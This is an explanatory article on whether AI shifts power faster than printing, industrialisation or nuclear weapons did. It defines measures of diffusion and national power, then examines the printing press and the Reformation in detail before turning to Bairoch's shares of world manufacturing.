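# Is AI shifting power faster than earlier technologies did? A comparison with printing, industrialisation and nuclear weapons

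## What a power shift is and how its speed is measured

New technologies have repeatedly changed who holds political and economic power. In sixteenth-century Europe, the printing press helped religious reformers break the Catholic Church's control over doctrine in much of the north. Steam engines and factories made Britain, and later Germany and the United States, far stronger than states that had once been more powerful. Nuclear weapons gave two governments, and then a few more, the means to destroy almost any opponent. Artificial intelligence (AI) has spread quickly since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Many people now ask whether AI is also shifting power, and whether it is doing so faster than printing, industrialisation or nuclear weapons did.

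A technology can spread quickly to many users, quickly make one group richer or better armed than another, or quickly change who makes decisions. These speeds need not match. For example, a chatbot could reach a billion people in a year and leave the same governments, owners and voters in charge, while a weapon that only a few thousand people ever handle could reorder relations between great powers within a decade. People who call AI the fastest technology in history are mostly thinking of user counts, which are weak evidence about power.

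### Power, resources and who holds them

Power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others oppose them. The actor can be a state, a firm, a class or a ruler. Its power resources are whatever it can use to get those outcomes, such as economic output, weapons, money, skilled people and computing capacity. Resources do not guarantee the outcomes. The United States had far more money and weapons than North Vietnam and still failed to get what it wanted there.

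Political scientists have not settled whether to study power through its results or through the resources behind it. Robert Dahl looked at results, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would otherwise not do. Hans Morgenthau paid more attention to the elements of national strength, such as population, industry and arms. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online text on conflict research, places most conflict scholars today nearer to Morgenthau. This is probably because resources are easier to measure. Tonnes of steel can be counted, but a government that quietly drops a policy because a stronger neighbour would object leaves almost nothing to count. The Relative National Power project at the University of Denver falls between the two approaches, treating power as a state's potential to realise the outcomes it desires. Potential takes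 time to turn into results, and a comparison of AI with older technologies depends in large part on how long that takes.

A power shift is a lasting change in the relative power of two or more actors. If every army in a region doubles in size, all of the states have more resources, but no power shift has occurred because none has gained on the others.

A claim that a technology shifts power "faster" is also incomplete unless the parties are specified. Power can move between states, as when one overtakes another in industry or arms. It can move between companies and governments, for instance when a ministry comes to depend on a supplier it cannot replace. The balance between owners and workers shows in pay, hours and who wins strikes. The balance between rulers and citizens shows in who may vote, publish or protest, and in how much a ruler needs the cooperation of the people who pay taxes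 and fill the army. One technology can shift these balances in different directions at once. The same machines might strengthen a state against its rivals and weaken that state's weavers against their employers.

A reasonable working rule is that a change in the balance of power counts as a power shift only if it outlasts the crisis, boom or war that produced it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes a stricter test for a related idea, "transformative" change. Such change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity passes this test because removing it now would probably kill a great many people. A power shift need not pass it, since states that rise can also fall. Even the looser rule is hard to apply to AI, because changes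 since 2022 are at most about four years old.

### Five stages from invention to decision

It helps to split the path from a new technology to a new balance of power into five stages.

1. Invention: someone produces a version that works.
2. First use: people in a given country begin to use it. The years between invention and this point are the adoption lag.
3. Wide use: the technology spreads from its first users to most of those who could use it. Economists call this spread diffusion.
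4. A change in resources: some actors gain output, money, arms or skilled people relative to others.
5. A change in who decides: an actor starts to win disputes that it would earlier have lost. It may impose a treaty, force through a law or keep a regulator out.

The conversion lag is the time from wide or decisive use to the fifth stage. The definition includes decisive use because some technologies matter without ever spreading widely. Economists call a technology such as steam or electricity "general-purpose" when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons do not fit that description but still transformed warfare and international relations. The third stage hardly exists for such a technology, and counting its users would miss the power shift entirely.

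The stages can overlap, and a technology can stall at any of them. Tracking them also requires different kinds of evidence. There are good statistics for the second and third stages. For the fourth, the statistics are reasonable for states and patchier for everyone else. For the fifth, historians mostly have to argue about particular treaties, elections and laws.

### Adoption lags and intensity of use

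The oldest measure of spread is the share of possible users who have taken a technology up. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that deals with patents and trademarks, traces this approach to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 followed hybrid corn seed across American states. The share rose along an S-shaped curve: slowly while most farmers waited to see how their neighbours fared, then steeply, then slowly again as only the reluctant remained. The usual formula for such a curve is

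Y = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where Y is the share of adopters in year t, L is the level at which the curve flattens out, a fixes its position in time, and b is the speed. The formula gives a simple measure of pace. Going from 10 percent to 90 percent of the final level takes about 4.4 / b years, so a b of 0.44 means ten years.

By that sort of measure, consumer goods spread faster as the twentieth century went on. Van den Bulte's study, as reported by WIPO, covered 31 electrical household products introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s, that time had roughly halved.

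The share of adopters does not measure how much each adopter uses a technology, though. A firm that opens a chatbot twice a month counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole accounts department around a chatbot. Later work therefore separates the date a technology arrives from its intensity of use, meaning how much a country, firm or person uses it after it arrives.

The standard study of this kind is by Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* They took 25 major technologies, from mechanised spindles (1779) to the internet (1983), in 139 countries. For each country and technology they had a yearly series of some physical quantity, such as tonnes of steel from a given type of furnace or the number of computers. They then used the fact that such curves, drawn on a logarithmic scale, have much the same shape everywhere. A country's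 curve mostly differs from another's by sitting further to the right, because the technology came later, or lower down, because the country uses less of it. Leaving out the terms that adjust for national income, the equation is

y = b₁ + b₂t + b₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. For a given technology, b₂ and b₃ are the same in every country, while D and b₁ vary by country. The logarithm term climbs steeply just after a technology arrives, then flattens. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore indicates a recent arrival, and the method infers D from the bend. Once the bend has faded, the height b₁ distinguishes one country from another. The method measures intensity by comparing this height with that of seventeen rich countries, including Japan, labelled Western in the paper.

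An adoption lag in this literature is usually estimated from the shape of a curve, not taken from a record of when each country first used the technology. The method fails where the data begin too late to show the curve's bend. From data on 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri kept only the 65 percent of country and technology pairs whose lags were plausible and statistically precise. Even among these, a tenth of the estimates for modern mail put its adoption at least five years before its invention. Comin and Mestieri also tested the main assumption, that the bend is the same everywhere, and could not reject it in 94 percent of cases. The averages are probably sound, but the estimate for any single country is less reliable.

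The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for spindles to 6 for the internet. For each later year of invention, the lag shrank by about 0.8 percent in Western countries and 1.1 percent in the others. Over a century of inventions, that cuts the Western lag to a little under half and the non-Western lag to about a third, so the gap in arrival dates narrowed. But the gap in intensity of use widened. Countries outside the West used technologies at about 47 percent of the Western level on average, and their relative intensity fell by 0.5 percent for each later year of invention, or roughly 40 percent over a century. The average estimate was 83 percent of the Western level for spindles and 27 percent for cars.

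New technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner, but this did not stop those countries from falling further behind in output, a basic source of power. In 1820 average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of how late technologies arrived and how intensively they were used into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three quarters of the increase. Differences in arrival dates accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity for that of the twentieth.

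Neither measure covers who controls a technology. A country can have a high intensity score even if foreign firms own the technology it uses, repair it and can switch it off.

### What the 2026 WIPO estimates add

In their WIPO working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this method to newer technologies, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G). They estimated lags and intensities for 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, almost the same as before. Overall, they report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

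The direction of that result is solid, but the 15-year figure is odd. Only two technologies in the study date from after 2000, with estimated lags of 7 years (3G) and 2 years (4G). A simple average over the thirteen technologies from 1950 onwards is about 17 years, so the figure may describe that longer period. If so, it overstates the lag for the newest digital technologies and hides how much physical technologies still vary. The estimated lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

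Fink and colleagues also report that the old divergence in intensity has reversed for the newest technologies. Developing economies use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced ones on average, but the figure is 110 percent for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. However, the data for these three networks count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The same study's estimates work out at about 43 percent for mobile phones themselves and about 44 percent for the internet. The sample is also thin, since only 57 percent of all the estimates passed the tests for plausibility and precision, and the post-1990 results for advanced economies depend on a dozen lag estimates. Infrastructure seems to have been converging, but it is much less clear whether use has.

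WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took around four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days. Both timings are correct, but they measure different things. Those for the telegraph and the car are estimates from decades of data on national use, while the one for ChatGPT shows only that somebody in each of those countries had logged on. WIPO leaves generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) out of its calculations of lag and intensity because the long data series they require do not exist yet.

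The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but electric cars were on the streets in the 1890s, and starting there would add about eighty years to the lag. For AI, the lag is a matter of days if counted from ChatGPT's release and about seventy years if counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of starting point for each technology, such as the first version that ordinary people could use.

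### National power in a single number

Moving from spread to resources, the relation with the best data is the one between states. The most common index is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which runs from 1816 to 2022 in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset that political scientists began to assemble in the 1960s. It uses six resources: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. For each, the index takes a state's share of the world total, and then it averages the six shares:

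CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A state with 10 percent of the world's soldiers, steel and each of the other four resources would score 0.10. The index suits the study of power shifts because it measures shares of world totals. A state's score can therefore fall in a year when all six of its resources grew.

The index has well-known weaknesses. Two of its six items count people, so populous poor countries score well. Steel output, a good guide to industrial strength in 1900, is a poor one now. Nuclear warheads count only through the money spent on them, and advanced chips hardly count at all. Correlates of War warns that each of the six series has quirks that limit comparison across time. Its list of corrections includes a typing error in the number of Russian soldiers in 2000, which had raised Russia's score for that year from 0.05 to 0.11. The current version stops in 2022, so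 it covers nothing that happened after ChatGPT appeared.

Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, a 2018 article in the journal International Security, objects to the whole family of gross measures. A large population produces a lot, but it also eats, ages and needs policing, and what a state can use against others is what remains after those costs. The Opium Wars of the nineteenth century show the problem. China's economy and military budget were more than twice the size of Britain's, and it had 800,000 troops against the 7,000 that Britain sent. Britain won. As a rough measure of net resources, Beckley multiplies total output by output per person:

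Net power index = GDP × (GDP / population)

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea of combining total and per-person output to the economic historian Paul Bairoch. If two states have equal GDP but one has four times the population of the other, the less populous state scores four times as high on the index.

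The net index does better on cases like Britain and China, but it is still a proxy. It uses output per person to stand in for efficiency and low internal costs. The formula leaves out weapons, allies and technology, so having nuclear missiles does not raise a poor state's score. For dates before the twentieth century, both inputs are also reconstructions by economic historians, with wide margins of error. CINC and the net index therefore work best together. A finding that one state gained on another is fairly safe if both measures show it, and when they disagree it is usually worth finding out why.

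### Owners, workers and firms

Inside a country the standard measure of the balance between owners and workers is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as opposed to owners of capital:

Labour share = wages and other pay for work / national income

If a technology lets firms produce the same goods with fewer people, labour's share of income may fall even while total income rises. This share is hard to measure precisely because a self-employed plumber's earnings are partly pay and partly profit, and statisticians have to guess at the split. It also counts a chief executive's salary as labour income, just like a cleaner's. Wages can rise while the share falls, as long as profits rise faster, so a falling share is compatible with better living standards. But it does suggest that owners are collecting more of the gains, and with them more of the money that pays for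 lobbying, newspapers and further investment. The labour share doesn't measure workers' political power, meaning whether they may organise, strike and vote.

To measure the power of companies, economists usually start with market concentration. The simplest measure is the combined market share of the largest few firms, often four. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index instead sums the squares of every firm's percentage share, which gives large firms more weight. Five firms with 20 percent each score 2,000, while one firm with 60 percent and four with 10 percent each score 4,000. Both measures depend on how the analyst defines the market, since a company may hold half the market for AI models but a tiny part of the market for software. Concentration is also a much better guide to a firm's position among its rivals than to its position towards the state, because a concentrated industry can still be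 entirely obedient to its government.

There is no accepted index of the balance of power between companies and governments. Comparing a firm's revenue with a state's budget is common but mostly misleading, because a government can tax, legislate and arrest in ways that a firm with the same income cannot. It is more useful to look at how much a government depends on a company, for example whether it could get the same service elsewhere or provide it itself. For rulers and citizens, the share of adults who can vote is easy to count and compare, but it doesn't measure citizens' power in countries where voting decides nothing.

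### Jumps counted in years of earlier progress

Some technologies arrive as a sudden leap in what people can do, and an average over decades would hide it. The research group AI Impacts has a way of expressing the size of such leaps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt change in the history of technology, the cotton gin among them. For each one they looked for a measurable quantity, such as speed or explosive force, and asked how many years of progress at the earlier rate the leap was worth. In its simplest form:

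Jump in years = size of the jump / yearly progress before it

If a speed record has been rising by 2 kilometres per hour each year and a new vehicle raises it by 60, the jump equals 30 years of progress at the earlier rate. Where progress is exponential, the jump is measured in doublings. If performance has doubled every ten years, a new model that is eight times as good has improved by three doublings, which is also 30 years of progress.

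Very large jumps in technological progress are rare, but they do happen. AI Impacts' *The search for discontinuities* covers 37 technological trends and reports ten events that clearly contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once, and five more that contributed between ten and a hundred years. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) counts 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

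The method's weakness is that someone has to choose "the earlier rate". When AI Impacts fitted one straight line to the whole history of land speed records, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. When it split the same records into several straight stretches, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The problem is worse when the earlier trend is nearly flat, because almost any improvement then equals centuries of progress. The method also measures performance, which belongs to the first of the five stages. A bomb a thousand times as strong as its predecessors is a huge jump in explosive force on the day of the test, but how much it changes the balance of power between states depends on who has it, how many they have, and whether anyone believes they would use it.

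### Relative doubling time

None of these measures allows a direct comparison between, say, Germany's industrial rise against Britain and one firm's rise against another. For that it is useful to have a number that ignores the units. The relative doubling time is the number of years it takes for the ratio between two actors' shares of a resource to double. If the ratio changes at a steady proportional pace, then

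T = (years elapsed × ln 2) / ln(final ratio / initial ratio)

where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. The formula follows from writing the final ratio as the initial ratio multiplied by 2^(years elapsed / T) and solving for T.

In an invented example, state A's share of world output rises from 10 percent to 20 percent over 20 years, while state B's falls from 40 percent to 30 percent. The ratio of A to B rises from 10/40, or 0.25, to 20/30, or about 0.67. It has grown by a factor of 2.67, whose natural logarithm is 0.98, so T = (20 × 0.693) / 0.98, or about 14 years. A's own share took the full 20 years to double. T is shorter because it also reflects the fall in B's share, which affects the balance between them too. Calculated from B's side, T is minus 14 years, which means that B's relative position halves in that time.

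T can mislead in three ways. It ignores the size of the shares, so a company that goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of a market in one year has a doubling time of about a year, even though the change is probably too small for anyone to notice. It also cannot measure a shift that starts from zero, because the initial ratio is then zero. This makes it unusable for the moment when one state has a new weapon and the other has none. Finally, T depends on the period chosen, because a long period averages out short bursts of change. Comparing AI's fastest three years with the average over a century of industrialisation would make AI look faster whether or not it is.

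The choice of index matters just as much. Suppose A's GDP doubles relative to B's in 20 years while both populations stay the same. Measured by GDP, T is 20 years. Beckley's index in effect squares GDP here, so the ratio quadruples over the same period and T drops to 10 years. Doubling times are therefore comparable only when they are based on the same kind of resource, and even then a difference of a few years means little.

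Relative doubling time measures the fourth stage, the change in resources. The fifth stage has no formula, only the conversion lag, which is the time between the date when use of the technology became wide or decisive and the date of a visible change in who could impose decisions. Historians can disagree about both dates by decades, so it is usually better to give a range than a single figure. The measure is also biased, because people study printing, steam and the bomb for having shifted power and leave out the many inventions that spread widely but shifted very little. For AI, the end date may not have come yet. Where no change in who can impose decisions is visible so far, we know only that the lag is longer than the time that has passed, and the change may never come.

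## The printing press and the Reformation, 1450 to 1600

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in the German city of Mainz between 1446 and 1450. East Asian printers had already used carved wooden blocks for centuries, and Korean printers had cast metal type before Gutenberg was born. He found a way to cast durable letters in quantity from a mixture of lead, tin and antimony that he and his partners kept secret. His Bible was on sale by 1455. By about 1525 the first German rulers had broken with the pope, and some were already seizing monasteries. Historians and economists still disagree about how much the press contributed to these changes.

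### From one workshop to 205 cities

Knowledge of Gutenberg's secret technique soon spread beyond Mainz. A Strasbourg workshop printed a Bible in 1459, and over the next decades Gutenberg's former apprentices, and the people they trained, carried the technique across Europe. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counted 205 cities that had a press by 1500. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most printers needed a backer, and 40 of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press in 1500. Dittmar notes in a later summary that printing was a new trade outside the guild rules, and that neither scribes nor princes nor the Church resisted it.

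The real price of books fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500. Even so, according to *Print and the Reformation* (2017), an article in the journal Church History, the first printers produced thousands of copies for a market with too few buyers.

The Church was one of the early printers' biggest customers. It ordered papal bulls, popular works of piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates of remission for sin whose sale Martin Luther would later attack (Rubin 2012, a draft of *Printing and Protestants*). In 1479 Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, brought in three printers from Strasbourg to produce a service book for his diocese and gave them the exclusive right to print it. According to a commentary in the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright, he mainly wanted an accurate, uniform text. For its first sixty years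 or so, print probably helped the existing authorities more than it threatened them.

### How cheap print loosened the Church's hold on doctrine

In October 1517 Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated 95 theses against the sale of indulgences. Others had attacked the Church's wealth and doctrine before him, including Jan Hus of Prague, whom a Church council had burned in 1415. Hus's followers had to copy his writings by hand, whereas Luther's theses were in print in Wittenberg, Leipzig, Nuremberg, Landshut and Basel within about two months, as Zhao (2023) shows in *Rethinking "Distance From"*. Papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses by January 1518. Rubin reports that Luther's thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520.

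The Church's control of doctrine depended on its ability to silence a dissenter and destroy what he had written. This was feasible when a text existed in a few dozen manuscripts. Print made it much harder, partly because a popular text soon had several independent printers, each under a different city government. Books were heavy and damp ruined them, so a Strasbourg printer who saw demand for a Wittenberg pamphlet usually reprinted it instead of ordering copies, as Dittmar explains. In 1521 the Edict of Worms condemned Luther as a heretic throughout the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered the German lands. By about 1525, according to Zhao, printers in 27 cities had produced at least 778 editions of his pamphlets.

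Most of these pamphlets were in German, which brought arguments about salvation to the public as well as the Latin-speaking clergy. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found a sharp rise in vernacular religious printing immediately after 1517, even in cities whose presses were Catholic. Catholic authors replied in print, but *Centers of Catholic and Protestant Printing (16th century)* (German History in Documents and Images) notes that Protestant output outpaced theirs, above all in the vernacular.

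Few people could read well, though, and the historian Robert Scribner stressed the role of sermons, conversation and reading aloud in spreading the Reformation. Even Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, whose history of the book celebrates printing, called the idea that printing produced the Reformation a "ridiculous thesis". The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because although preachers converted the towns, many of them probably got their arguments from pamphlets.

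Ownership of the presses also mattered. Dittmar and Seabold (2019), in *New media and competition*, studied what printers in each city published between 1454 and 1600 and how many firms competed there. Close to 40 percent of printing cities had a single firm, and where there were several, they often formed cartels. Dittmar and Seabold classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by statistical patterns in their authors' language. In German-speaking cities, more competition before 1517 was associated with more religious printing afterwards, especially Protestant printing. Cities with more Protestant printing in the first years after 1517 were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which set up public schooling and other services.

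Printers might have competed more in towns that were already restless, so Dittmar and Seabold looked at the deaths of master printers shortly before the Reformation. These deaths tended to break up local cartels and let newcomers in, and their timing had nothing to do with a town's religious mood. The pattern still held in this test. A likely reason is that a printer with a secure monopoly risked losing the business of a bishop or council by printing Luther, while one with rivals needed to print whatever sold.

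### What happened to cities with a press

Economists have found no trace of printing in estimates of productivity or income per person for whole economies. Books were a tiny industry, so even a large fall in their price could not change national totals much. Dittmar compared the population growth of individual cities that had acquired a press by 1500 with that of similar cities that had not. Most of these cities have no wage or income figures, so Dittmar used population growth as a proxy for prosperity. This is reasonable for the period because more people died in cities than were born there, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants.

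Dittmar estimates that cities with printing presses grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities between 1500 and 1600. Simpler comparisons that control for size, ports, rivers, universities and political status give a smaller advantage of about 21 percent (0.19 on a logarithmic scale). The same cities had shown no significant advantage between 1400 and 1500, before a press could have made much difference. Dittmar's explanation is that presses printed hundreds of commercial manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates, and merchants in printing cities got them first.

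The advantage was concentrated in seaports. Among cities without ports, it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for ports compares 16 that had early presses with 29 that did not, so a few fast-growing ports account for much of the result.

In the published version of *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) estimates that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. In the 2012 draft, the estimated effect fell from 52 points in 1530 to 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. Rubin suggests that early printing helped the Reformation catch on, while politics and the wider spread of presses had more to do with where it lasted.

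### Distance from Mainz

Printers did not settle in towns at random. They went where there were readers and money, and such towns might have grown faster, or listened to Luther, without any press at all. Dittmar and Rubin both tried to solve this problem with what economists call an instrument: a factor that influences who gets a technology but has no other route to the outcome. Their instrument was a city's distance from Mainz. Since only a few men knew the secret of casting type, and they spread outward from Mainz, nearby cities tended to get presses sooner whatever their prospects. The estimate is then a ratio:

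Effect of a press = (change in growth with distance) / (change in press adoption with distance)

In Dittmar's data, a city about 2.7 times as far from Mainz as another was 6 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and it grew by 0.03 less on a logarithmic scale over the next century. Dividing 0.03 by 0.06 gives 0.5, but the unrounded figures give 0.58, which appears to be the source of the headline "60 percent". Converted exactly from the logarithmic scale, 0.58 is 78 percent, and Dittmar's conclusion gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points.

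Zhao objects to the instrument on historical and statistical grounds. By 1480 there were presses in more than 120 cities across twelve of today's countries, so it is hard to see why distance from Mainz should still have held a city back in 1500. The statistical objection applies to any variable that measures distance from a place. Places close together resemble each other in many ways, and a distance can pick up any of those resemblances. Zhao simulated an outcome that depended entirely on distance from one random point. Distance from a different, irrelevant point seemed to explain the outcome at the strictest conventional level of significance in 92 percent of trials. Even when the outcome had spread from fifty centres, distance from the irrelevant point looked significant 60 percent of the time.

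Zhao's most detailed replications concern a related instrumental variable, distance from Wittenberg, which other economists have used to explain where Protestantism spread. Distance from 24 of 25 alternative places, including an arbitrary spot in the Black Forest, also predicted Protestantism, and being closer to Rome seemed to make a town more Protestant.

Dittmar had run a similar test, replacing distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. None gave a significant effect, and some of the estimates were implausibly large. Such estimates usually mean that an instrument barely predicts adoption, so distance from Mainz probably does help predict which cities got a press. It is much harder to show that this distance had no other connection with growth, because Mainz lies on the Rhine, in the middle of the trade routes between Italy and the Low Countries.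 Dittmar reports no significant link between distance and growth before printing, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the estimate for 1400 to 1500 is larger than the later one (0.05 against 0.03) and is just less precise.

Rubin's result is more vulnerable to this problem than Dittmar's. Cities far from Mainz were often in Spain or southern Italy, where hostile rulers would have suppressed a Reformation with or without presses, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. The 29 points are best read as a strong association, and we don't know how much of it is causal.

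Several findings do not depend on distance. One is that printing cities grew about a fifth more than comparable cities, although printers' choice of location may explain some of this. Another is Dittmar and Seabold's evidence from printers' deaths, which is the best reason to think that print helped cause religious change. Zhao's own work shows that Luther's writings crossed the Empire in months, which supports the view that print spread ideas quickly. But if Luther's ideas were available almost everywhere by the early 1520s, availability can't explain why some territories turned Protestant and others stayed Catholic. Italy stayed Catholic even though it had 56 printing cities by 1500, compared with 40 in Germany, counting both within today's borders.

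### From monasteries to princes

*Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) provides the most direct measure of a power shift in this period. It starts from the premise that rulers needed the Church's blessing to look legitimate, and gave it land, tax exemptions and a share of political authority in return. As long as there was only one Church, it could demand a lot. Luther's followers offered princes legitimacy in return for much less, which strengthened the bargaining position of every ruler, including those who remained Catholic.

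To see who gained, Cantoni and colleagues collected the opening and closing dates of 3,094 monasteries in the German lands and counted how many were open within 25 kilometres of each of about 2,200 towns. The count was steady until 1517. By 1600 it had fallen by more than two thirds around towns whose lords became Protestant, but by much less where lords stayed Catholic.

The closures mattered for power because much of the monasteries' wealth went to princes. Protestant theologians wanted it for pastors, schools and the poor, and in Luther's Saxony monastic property funded a common chest for orphans and the poor. But Cantoni and colleagues found that lords enriched themselves significantly in 16 of 18 Protestant territories. The ruler of Hesse kept 40 percent of the monastic wealth there, and by 1565 it supplied a seventh of the state's revenue. Count Enno II of East Frisia turned one monastery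 into his summer residence and another into a house for his brother.

In the small lordship of Ruppin, north of Berlin, the ruler's share of the land rose from 21 percent in 1500 to 39 percent in 1600. That is a relative doubling time of about 79 years, measured against everyone else's share. If nearly all the change came after Ruppin turned Protestant in 1539, the doubling time is closer to 48 years. One small territory can't represent all of Germany, but few other figures from the period allow this calculation.

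After 1517, graduates of universities that became Protestant increasingly took their first jobs outside the Church, often in administration, and students turned from theology towards law and the arts. New building shifted from churches to palaces and government offices. In the data, areas that later became Protestant did not differ from Catholic areas in either respect before 1517, which makes it more likely that the Reformation caused these changes.

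Rulers began seizing monasteries in the 1520s, but their legal title remained insecure for a generation. The Church sued for the monasteries' return in the Empire's highest court, and in 1530 Protestant princes formed a military alliance, the Schmalkaldic League, partly to keep what they had taken. The emperor defeated the League in 1547, yet the settlement that followed effectively legalised the earlier seizures. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg established that each prince would decide the religion of his own territory. Church courts lost their jurisdiction in Protestant lands, and the pope could no longer impose doctrine there. This lasting change in who made decisions counts as a shift in power.

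Power shifted from clergy to princes and city councils, and ordinary readers gained much less. The peasants who rebelled across Germany between 1524 and 1526 also had their demands printed, but the lords put down the revolt, and Luther sided with the lords.

Cantoni and colleagues measure the effects of the Reformation, and only indirectly those of printing. The press caused the transfer of monastic wealth only to the extent that it caused the Reformation, and that extent remains uncertain.

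### Censors, sultans and the word "democratized"

Rulers who had left printing alone began to regulate it once they saw its political effects. After Basel issued an ordinance for its printers, the free imperial cities issued at least 24 more, many with rules on censorship, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. Rome published its first general Index of Forbidden Books in 1559. Enforcement was patchy because a book banned in one city could come from another. Zhao notes that printers also often put a false place or name on the title page. Still, censors backed by determined rulers kept several territories Catholic.

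Printing barely spread among the Muslim majority in the Ottoman Empire. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the 1490s, but the first press for books in Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s, some 270 years after Gutenberg's. Historians dispute whether the sultans ever banned printing outright or whether demand was too low. In *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West*, Hippe (2015) compared Europe, Korea and the Ottoman Empire and concluded that governments had a major impact on printing in all three. Cantoni and colleagues, drawing on Rubin's later work, suggest why Muslim rulers might have restricted printing. These rulers relied more than European ones on religious endorsement, so they had more to lose from anything that weakened the scholars who gave it.

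Promoters of AI now often say that "the printing press democratized knowledge" and that AI will do the same. The book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025), in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, objects to nearly every word of the slogan. Drimmer argues that presses depended on paper, roads and people who could already read, and that Gutenberg's investors would hardly have funded a product with no market. Democracy, on this account, is about political representation, not how many people can buy something. Drimmer also considers much of what the presses produced to be rubbish.

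Drimmer is right about democracy, since the Reformation gave few people a vote and its main political winners in Germany were hereditary princes. Drimmer's objection is weaker against the more modest claim that cheap copies made a monopoly on doctrine harder to defend.

### Dates for the five stages

| Stage | Printing and the Reformation |
|---|---|
| Invention | 1446 to 1450, in Mainz |
| First use | Strasbourg by 1459; on average 1476 among cities that had a press by 1500; the 1720s for printing in Ottoman Turkish |
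| Wide use | Between 1480 (more than 120 cities) and 1500 (205 cities) |
| Change in resources | From the 1520s to about 1600, as rulers took over Church property |
| Change in who decides | From about 1525 in the first Protestant territories; 1555 in imperial law |

The conversion lag was between 25 years (1500 to 1525) and 75 years (1480 to 1555) if counted from when printing was in wide use. It falls to between 8 and 38 years if counted from 1517, when Luther put print to decisive political use. The choice of starting point matters more than any uncertainty in the dates, because presses were common for decades before anyone used them to challenge the Church successfully.

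## Industrialisation and the balance between states, 1750 to 1913

Printing mostly shifted power within countries, but industrialisation also shifted it between them. In 1750 China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, nearly all of them by hand, while Britain made about 2 percent. By 1880 Britain made more than China and India combined, and by 1913 the United States made more than twice as much as Britain.

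### Bairoch's shares of world manufacturing

The table gives percentages of world output, taken from a 1982 article by Paul Bairoch. The figures include handicrafts as well as factory goods. "Britain" means the United Kingdom, and "India" means the whole subcontinent.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 24.5 |
| 1800 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
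| 1830 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 29.8 | 17.6 |
| 1860 | 19.9 | 4.9 | 7.2 | 19.7 | 8.6 |
| 1880 | 22.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| 1900 | 18.5 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 1913 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 32.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Most readers know these estimates from Paul Kennedy's 1987 book on the great powers. The blog post *Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (kwharbaugh, 2005) copies Kennedy's tables, and the textbook table in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* matches them. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) gives the same shares for China and India and continues them to 1913. This agreement makes copying errors unlikely, but it is not evidence that the estimates are right, because all three versions go back to Bairoch's article.

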